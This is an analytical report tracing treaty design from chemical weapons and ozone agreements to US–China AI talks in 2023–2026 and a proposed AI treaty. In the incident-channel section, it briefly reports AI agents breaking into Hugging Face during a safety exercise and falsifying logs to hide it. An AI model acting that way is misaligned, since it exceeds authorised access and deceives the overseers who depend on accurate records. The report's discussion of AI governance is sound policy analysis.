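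Attackers have also used nerve agents against individuals. North Korea, which has never joined the convention, is widely blamed for killing Kim Jong-nam, its leader's half-brother, with VX in 2017. In 2018 attackers used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW confirmed the substance's identity, and its members added Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Skripal attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

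Chemical inspection works well against arsenals large enough for a war, but poorly against a government that wants only enough nerve agent for one murder, because a few grams are almost as hard to find as a vial of bacteria.

### Did the weak biological treaty block a stronger one?

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on possession in force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Voluntary reports | Compulsory |
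| Inspection | None | Routine visits, and challenge inspections on demand |
| Permanent staff | A small support unit | An international inspectorate |
| Stocks destroyed under inspection | None | 72,304 tonnes |
| Gravest known breach by a party | Soviet programme | Syrian attacks |

The French delegate's 1971 warning now looks perceptive, because the early treaty could have made it harder to agree on inspection later. In the chemical talks, a government that wanted its rivals to give up their stocks had to accept inspectors as part of the same bargain. When negotiators turned to biological inspection in 1995, biological weapons were already illegal, so governments would have had to admit foreign inspectors in return for promises they already had on paper. The United States could therefore reject the 2001 draft and still say that it supported the ban.

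But biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent for a campaign, and special plants to make and store it. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial, using equipment that also makes vaccines, and can quickly destroy the evidence. Sosnkowski saw this problem in 1925, before any weak treaty could have caused it.

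Biological weapons programmes are hard to inspect, but inspectors can uncover them. UN inspectors exposed Iraq's programme in 1995, partly because Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. However, the Security Council had forced Iraq, a defeated country, to accept the inspectors' powers, and few governments would accept such inspections voluntarily.

The dates help to separate the two explanations. In 1971 the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors for any weapon, and it maintained this position until Gorbachev. If Britain had insisted on inspection, there would almost certainly have been no biological ban for another fifteen years or more. The chemical talks also failed to produce an agreement in those years, even though there was no weak ban on possession to hold them back. The early treaty therefore probably did not block any progress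 up to 1987.

Having a separate treaty on biological weapons may have done some harm after 1987. For about five years, Moscow was willing to accept inspectors whom Western governments were eager to send. Negotiators in Geneva spent that time on chemical weapons, in part because a treaty already banned biological ones. By the time the Ad Hoc Group met, Russia was closing its military laboratories to visitors. If both weapons had stayed in one negotiation, the treaty of 1993 might have included some biological inspection. Objections from drug companies and defence laboratories might also have prevented any treaty.

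Toxins, which are poisons made by living things, fall under both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties. The chemical convention puts two of them, ricin from castor beans and saxitoxin from marine microbes, under its strictest controls, so states must declare facilities that make them and admit inspectors. No such rule applies to anthrax or smallpox. Part of the reason is technical, since germs, unlike toxins, can reproduce. But states' acceptance of inspections for two biological poisons is slight evidence that the decision to negotiate chemical and biological weapons separately still matters, even if the difficulty of inspecting biology matters more.

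## The ozone treaties: a framework first, limits later

The ozone treaties are the strongest historical case for starting small. Like the biological weapons treaty, they began weakly, but governments quickly strengthened them. In March 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that limited no chemicals. Two and a half years later they agreed to halve their use of the most important ozone-depleting chemicals. They have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaties.

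### A convention without limits

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans, refrigerators and foams, release ozone-destroying chlorine in this layer. They also called for a boycott, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025). In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans.

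When talks on a treaty began in the early 1980s, the United States and its allies proposed that everyone adopt a similar ban. The European Community, the largest producer, proposed a cap on production capacity like the one it already had, which left its factories plenty of room to grow. Each proposal would have required much less change from its sponsors than from the other side. Nobody had yet observed serious ozone loss, so neither side had much reason to give way, and the negotiators left limits out of the treaty.

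*The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* requires its parties to take "appropriate measures" against activities that may harm the ozone layer, but only in accordance with the convention and any protocols they have joined. There were no protocols in 1985, so the parties' practical duties were to do research, exchange information and meet regularly. The *Vienna Convention Final Act* (UNEP, 1985) records that the conference that adopted the convention asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to serve as secretariat for the time being and to continue the talks on CFCs, with a protocol to follow in 1987 if possible.

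The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol. They therefore agreed to the protocol before they could see whether others would comply with the convention. The convention gave governments a forum, a target date and a habit of looking at the same science, rather than a record of compliance.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

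Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. The United States had asked for an eventual cut of 95 percent, while the European Community had wanted little more than a freeze. Under the compromise, production and consumption of five CFCs would stay at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then fall to 20 percent below those levels from mid-1993 and 50 percent below them from mid-1998. Three halons, gases used to fight fires, would stay at 1986 levels from 1992.

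Countries that joined also had to restrict their trade with countries that did not. East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), reproduces the rules. Each party had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Under the protocol, a country's consumption is its production plus its imports minus its exports, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 units and sold 20 to a non-party, its consumption was 80 under the old rule and 100 under the new one, so the sale used up part of the allowance for its own consumers.

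Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years.

The most unusual provision let the parties tighten limits without a new treaty. They had to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, using assessments by expert panels. They could then change the timetable for any listed chemical by consensus or, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote of parties that together accounted for at least half of consumption. An adjustment binds every party after six months without ratification, even those that voted against it. New chemicals require an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, as LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains.

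A government that joined the Montreal Protocol in 1987 accepted future limits without knowing what they would be. In practice the parties have always adjusted the limits by consensus, but a government that objects knows that the others could outvote it.

### From London to Kigali

The cuts agreed in 1987 would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere. The parties used both procedures to go further. The dates below are for industrial countries.

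| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride end by 2000, and methyl chloroform by 2005; a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs end by 1996 and halons by 1994; limits on methyl bromide and on HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide ends by 2005; countries must license imports and exports |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs end about ten years earlier than planned |
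| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs, another substitute, fall by 85 percent by 2036 |

Without the fund, China and India, the two largest developing countries, might not have joined the protocol. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted joining, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In London the richer parties promised $160 million over three years to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, although nearly half of this is unspent money from earlier years.

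The Kigali Amendment extended the protocol beyond its original purpose by covering HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Companies had adopted HFCs because of the protocol. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the amendment, and the WMO, the UN's weather agency, expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The protocol has no inspectorate. Governments report their own figures, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Scientists have more difficulty tracing emissions to their source where there are few measuring stations. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties discussed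 adding stations but could not agree on how to run them, even though the air contains more of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 than governments' reported emissions account for.

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if policies did not change, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Some researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to last into the 2070s. One reason is an exemption for feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of feedstocks would escape, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues' *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock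 emissions are rising and, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

A single year's ozone hole is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that tracks the hole with NASA, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather. It quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

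### Why governments moved so fast

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which no model had predicted. The discovery alarmed the public, but it explains the haste of the 1990 London agreement better than it explains the first cut, agreed in Montreal in September 1987. Delegates there agreed to halve CFC use before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Flights over Antarctica produced the decisive measurements that same month, and the results came out after the delegates had gone home.

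The industry was also easy to persuade. A few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, since they would cost more and nobody had to buy them. In 1986 it endorsed an international limit, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont already faced restrictions at home, so it had good reason to want them abroad, especially if it expected to sell the replacements.

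Substitutes helped the protocol succeed, but many were still laboratory products in 1987, and the expected cuts in CFC supply gave companies a reason to develop them. Electronics firms, which used a CFC to clean circuit boards, found that they could use water-based cleaners or make boards that needed no cleaning. By 1990 a complete phase-out looked much cheaper than it had in 1987. In this respect the first limit caused the second. The process resembles the spillover that Haas observed in the coal and steel community, since businesses that had adapted to one rule gained from a stricter one.

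The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the estimated benefit was still about $1.4 trillion. Estimates that far into the future are rough, but the cuts would have been worth making alone even if this benefit was overstated by a factor of fifty.

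Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that perceived costs and benefits explain why the United States accepted the ozone protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate. In a reply printed with the article, Daniel Magraw objects that Sunstein understates how different the two problems are, and that governments may act for other reasons. He is right that a cost-benefit ratio leaves out much, including who pays. But a government that gains from acting alone does not need to trust others, which removes the main difficulty in most arms treaties.

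### Barrett on why states join

Not every country was in that position, and those that expected to gain less could have let others protect the ozone layer. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) proves for a simple model that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a treaty that enforces itself. Depending on the problem, "small" can mean fewer than three countries or as many as 200.

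An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A hundred identical countries can each make a cut that costs 10 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. If all of them cut, each has a net gain of 290. If only three cut, each gets 9 at a cost of 10, so they would not do it. If four cut, each gets 12, a net gain of 2. A treaty of four is stable, because if one member left, the other three would stop cutting and the country that left would lose its gain of 2. But a fifth member would have no reason to stay, because it would gain 5 by staying and 12 by leaving while the other four kept cutting.

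If the benefit of each cut were 0.101 instead of 3, cutting would be worthwhile only if all hundred countries did it, and all hundred would join. Each would then gain only 0.1. In this model, every country joins a treaty only when the treaty achieves very little.

Trade restrictions can change the result. Suppose the benefit is 3 again, members always make their cuts, and members trade only with each other, while outsiders trade only with outsiders. Trade with each partner is worth 0.2. A country that joins loses 7 on the cut, but it can now trade with members instead of outsiders. Once 68 others have joined, that change is worth more than 7, so every remaining country does better by joining. Below that point, countries do better outside.

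A treaty with such rules therefore needs to start with a large enough group. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when at least eleven states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. As more states joined, the market left to outsiders shrank. Inside Climate News describes a tipping point after which other countries practically had to join.

Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Refusing to buy CFCs from outsiders cost members little, and it kept production from moving abroad. The threat's effect is hard to measure because members rarely had to carry it out and the fund was attracting countries at the same time. India's case suggests that money mattered at least as much as the threat.

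### The same form applied to the climate

Governments copied this two-stage form for the climate, and the Council of Europe later used part of it for AI. The 1992 framework convention aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, set up yearly meetings and asked richer countries to try to return their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding limits for industrial countries for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels.

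The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and developing countries had no limits under it. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew without penalty. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the difference, plus 30 percent, in the next period, but it could refuse to accept a limit for that period. The limits for 2013 to 2020, which governments agreed on in 2012, also needed ratification and did not enter into force until the last day of 2020.

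The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated limits with pledges that each country chose for itself. Nearly every country joined, though the United States has since left twice. UNEP's projection of warming by 2100 under current policies has fallen from 3–3.5°C to 2.8°C since the agreement, though cheap solar power probably explains much of the drop. Countries would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035 if they kept all their pledges, but the most ambitious path UNEP assessed requires a 45 percent cut, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

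Barrett's analysis explains much of this difference. Cutting coal use is expensive for a country and mostly benefits others, so the incentive to stay out of a climate treaty is far stronger than it was for a treaty on CFCs. Kyoto had no trade restrictions to offset that incentive. Adding some would be difficult, because fossil fuels are used to make and transport almost everything countries trade. Barrett warned in 2008 that restrictions powerful enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suited it. Governments made such an agreement for HFCs in Kigali in 2016, under the ozone treaty. Barrett (2009) writes in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that the Montreal Protocol had by then done more than Kyoto to reduce greenhouse gases, because CFCs also warm the planet.

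### What mattered in the first step

The climate convention had almost everything the Vienna Convention had, including research, reporting, regular meetings and a procedure for adopting protocols. It also had more members and better science. A framework like this may speed up an agreement that governments are close to wanting, but the history of the climate convention shows that it can't make them want one.

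The first binding step, the 1987 protocol, made more difference. It covered only eight chemicals, but its 50 percent cut was large enough to get companies to invest in replacements, which a freeze might not have done. The trade rules and the adjustment procedure strengthened the protocol. They were in the text from the start, when the parties had the least reason to object to them, so they did not have to be negotiated later with governments that had grown used to doing without them. Differing deadlines, and later the fund, also let the parties avoid much of the usual trade-off between breadth and depth.

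The ozone problem itself had other features that helped. Few companies made CFCs, countries could replace them cheaply, and the largest consumer stood to gain even if it acted alone. The trade rules also depended partly on CFCs making up such a small part of world trade. An adjustment procedure like Montreal's would have spared the Kyoto parties their eight-year wait for ratification. But the American Senate had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of Kyoto's kind before the text was finished, and letting other countries tighten American limits would hardly have made Kyoto more acceptable to it.

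## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have the world's most advanced AI industries but no treaty about AI. Between November 2023 and November 2026 they took six steps towards cooperation. The first was a promise to hold talks, and the latest is an understanding on military AI that only American officials have described. None of them limits what either country may build. The steps resemble the duties to meet and share information in the 1985 ozone convention, but they are not part of a treaty and set no target date for binding limits.

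### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Press reports had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, but they made no such pledge. The American account said the talks would "address the risks of advanced AI systems", and China's account also listed the talks among the meeting's results.

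The United States sent technical experts to the talks in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result. Chinese state radio, in a report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, called the exchange constructive but said that Beijing had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. The two governments issued no joint statement.

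At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the sentence. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, call the results of the talks modest and this statement the most significant of them. They describe it as an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems, but it covers only the decision to use the weapons. A military could keep to it while using AI to detect missiles, choose targets and recommend a launch, even if the president had only a few minutes to check the recommendation before deciding.

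The United States gave up nothing at Lima, because it had already made a broader commitment with Britain and France in 2022. That commitment covered the actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as the decision itself. American officials had publicly asked China for a similar promise shortly before the Geneva talks. China therefore moved further than the United States, although nobody has shown that it had planned to let a machine launch its missiles. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the statement was not a formal agreement, because neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. They say the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

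The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. Scholars and former officials kept meeting unofficially. At a session in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants compared what each side means by "loss of control" and discussed AI and nuclear weapons on the basis of the Lima statement. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the session in *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Such meetings can give officials a shared vocabulary, but participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

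### The dialogue agreed in Beijing

The official talks resumed more because of a new AI model than because of the Lima statement. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release it publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point.

President Trump visited Beijing the following month. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed on an "intergovernmental dialogue" about AI, but China gave no details of its scope. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI.

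Specialists disagreed about what the dialogue should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wanted agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, hoped the governments would define red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both men expected too much. They wanted technical experts to compare notes regularly, with each country adopting whatever safety measures it found useful and neither making concessions. They would consider red lines only after these exchanges had built some trust.

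Chinese scholars also favoured narrow aims. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She proposed joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents, partly because one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for an attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested extending the Lima statement to other nuclear powers and adding detailed rules, since he thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had written.

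Bessent said in May that the talks could start within four to eight weeks. In mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander still described the dialogue as a proposal. Officials discussed AI in September, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, but as part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

### The incident channel agreed in Washington

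Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit and the Chinese government's statement the next day give almost the same account of the AI agreement. Both say the two countries will hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both documents.

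The texts differ on two small points. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American text also uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

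Neither text specifies which incidents the channel is for or what each side would have to report. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed this out within hours of the announcement.

The two governments also described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". Afterwards he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, in which China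 wants the United Nations to have a central role. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments therefore agree on this step but have publicly stated incompatible ideas about where further steps should lead.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV reports that, according to the Chinese account, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI. In the same account, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", much as he had said in Washington in September. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, which quotes this line, notes that the White House had not yet released its own account.

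The American version comes from interviews and a press briefing. Trump spoke to NBC on the day of the meeting, and some headlines then announced an agreement, among them BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). But according to a Reuters report carried by HuffPost Greece, Trump said only that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said that they had not gone into definitions. The next day he told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but did not say what they would contain or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

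Also on 20 November, Bessent said on CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

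These versions would forbid very different things. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about "any military decisions" might ban an AI system from controlling those guns, whereas a rule about major operations would not affect them. The second rule would be easy to keep, since no government is known to be planning to let a machine start a war. It would also leave open what "involved" means. Even an officer who approves hundreds of targets chosen by a computer, spending a few seconds on each, is involved in the decision.

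China has not publicly confirmed any of Bessent's versions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints Xinhua's version of Xi's remark beside Bessent's, and Xinhua's version does not mention military action. Five days after the meeting, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The White House did not respond when a reporter asked about it, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

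Bessent may have described a private conversation accurately. But China published the sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, so its silence this time suggests that Xi either did not agree to the same words or did not want to be held to them.

Both governments had also promised a meeting of the AI dialogue in November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government is known to have announced a separate session by the end of the month, though either could count the leaders' discussion at the summit as the promised meeting.

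Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs may well take up most of that meeting, because the two countries have not finished a deal to cut them and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

### What an incident channel needs

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow began working ten weeks after the two governments agreed on it, but it only had to carry messages that leaders had decided to send. A channel for AI incidents is harder to set up because the officials who run it must first find out that something has happened, often inside a private company. Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would each need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and that they would also have to appoint technical staff, protect sensitive information and agree on when to alert each other.

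Domestic rules require companies to report only some AI incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but there appears to be no equivalent federal law. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The Chinese rules were written for ordinary cyberattacks, but they would cover some accidents involving AI. A legal duty to report also helps only if the company knows what its systems have done. When nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

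The governments have not published a threshold for alerts, and specialists differ on what it is likely to be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would produce many alerts and reveal a lot about each country's AI systems, while a high one might delay warnings until after the damage.

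Neither government has announced who would staff the channel. Triolo suggests using existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff would need both technical knowledge and access to senior officials. Guo Shan, a partner at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that China does not know who it can talk to in a US administration divided over chip exports.

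The two sides have also published no rules for protecting what they tell each other, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on such rules. A useful warning might have to describe how an AI system broke into a network, and the other government could copy the method or use the same weakness before anyone repaired it. The recipient would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a government that had attacked on purpose could claim that one of its AI agents had escaped.

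As of late November 2026, the channel exists only as an agreement to build one. Even a partly built channel could help in a crisis, because a phone number and a named official are better than nothing when a power grid fails and each side suspects the other.

### New chip restrictions in the week of the summit

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to get around a ban on buying American chips by renting time on them in data centres in third countries. The new rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

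The chip rule broke no promise the United States had made to China about AI, since none of the six steps mentions chips. McGuire and the two Brookings authors argue that safety talks should stay separate from export controls, so that a dispute about one does not stop the other. The two governments seem to have kept them separate in Shenzhen. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned chips, and Xi asked only that the two sides handle their differences constructively.

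Keeping the subjects apart may get harder. China used the Geneva talks to complain about American restrictions. Guo Shan thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has already made talks on AI safety less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more confrontational period to begin when the new Congress meets in January.

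The chip controls also show that when the United States wants to change the course of AI in China, it acts alone, using measures that impose real burdens and that it can enforce. Its agreements with China are neither burdensome nor enforceable.

### Whether the steps lead anywhere

| Step | Did both governments confirm it? | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023: hold talks on AI | Yes | Refusing to meet |
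| Geneva, May 2024: the talks | Yes, in separate accounts | Nothing, because neither side promised anything |
| Lima, November 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in the same words | Letting a machine decide to launch, which the other side could hardly detect in advance |
| Beijing, May 2026: a dialogue on AI | Yes, but the American fact sheet left it out | Refusing to meet, though the leaders announced no date |
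| Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, in nearly the same words | Holding no exchange by the end of November, or never opening the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans involved in major military action | No, only the United States has described it | Starting a major operation without human involvement, though nobody has defined the terms |

People who see these steps as the first toward broader agreements can point to some progress. The two governments first agreed to talk, and have since agreed on a channel with a practical purpose. If Bessent is right, they have also extended the idea of human control from nuclear weapons to major military action in general. The talks resumed under a president who had opposed AI regulation, which suggests that the reasons for them do not depend on which party is in power in Washington. Sisson told VOA that even a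 modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said of the September summit as a whole that regular contact between officials could make stability last longer than friendship between two leaders would.

Sceptics can answer that no step has yet required either country to do anything it did not already want to do. A government that intended to cheat on a serious AI treaty could have taken all six steps, just as the dishonest state in the earlier two-step example keeps its first small promise. It is also doubtful that one step led to the next. More than two years passed between Geneva and the next official talks, and alarm about a new model did more to restart them than satisfaction with the Lima statement. McGuire thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most that relations between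 the two countries allow.

The evidence so far supports the sceptics on trust. But a communication channel that kept even one accident from being mistaken for an attack would be worth having, even between governments that never trust each other.

The understanding on military AI could test each government's willingness to accept limits if the two put it in writing and defined its terms. Both have reasons to want fast, automated forces. The Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions more quickly than its opponents, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, and in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A precise rule about which decisions a human must make, and how much time that person must have, could require both militaries to give up some of the speed they are trying to gain. Each government would therefore learn something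 from the other's willingness to sign, although it would still have trouble checking the other's compliance.

The incident channel could provide a test sooner. Suppose an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's network and Washington told Beijing before anyone in China had noticed. The United States would be inviting blame and revealing something about its technology, which a government that only wanted to look cooperative would be reluctant to do. But if the channel opens and then carries no reports, neither side will be able to tell whether the other had nothing to report or chose not to report it.

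## Proposed AI treaties and the order of steps they assume

The United States and China have so far accepted no agreement that would limit AI development, but researchers and campaigners have drafted some. They disagree about whether limits, inspectors or an institution should come first, much as Baruch and Gromyko did, and some have changed their minds.

### A draft agreement that begins with limits

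The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

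The limits on training would apply as soon as the agreement entered into force. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could give existing models no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. This last rule is needed because companies have already published many large models, and no government can take them back.

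Governments would then have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared buildings that inspectors can enter. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. For up to four months, nobody could fully check whether the parties were keeping the ban. Scher and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with the biggest sites and by asking governments to track chips before the agreement takes effect. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the training limit in under three hours, while 16 would need two years. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register the largest clusters on the first day and the smallest only in the second year, which seems to conflict with the 120-day deadline.

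The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms could let developers build more capable systems without exceeding the compute threshold. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the restrictions would cover research on more efficient AI chips, ways to spread training over many locations, and training methods that greatly increase general capabilities. AI for medical diagnosis and other narrow uses would stay legal.

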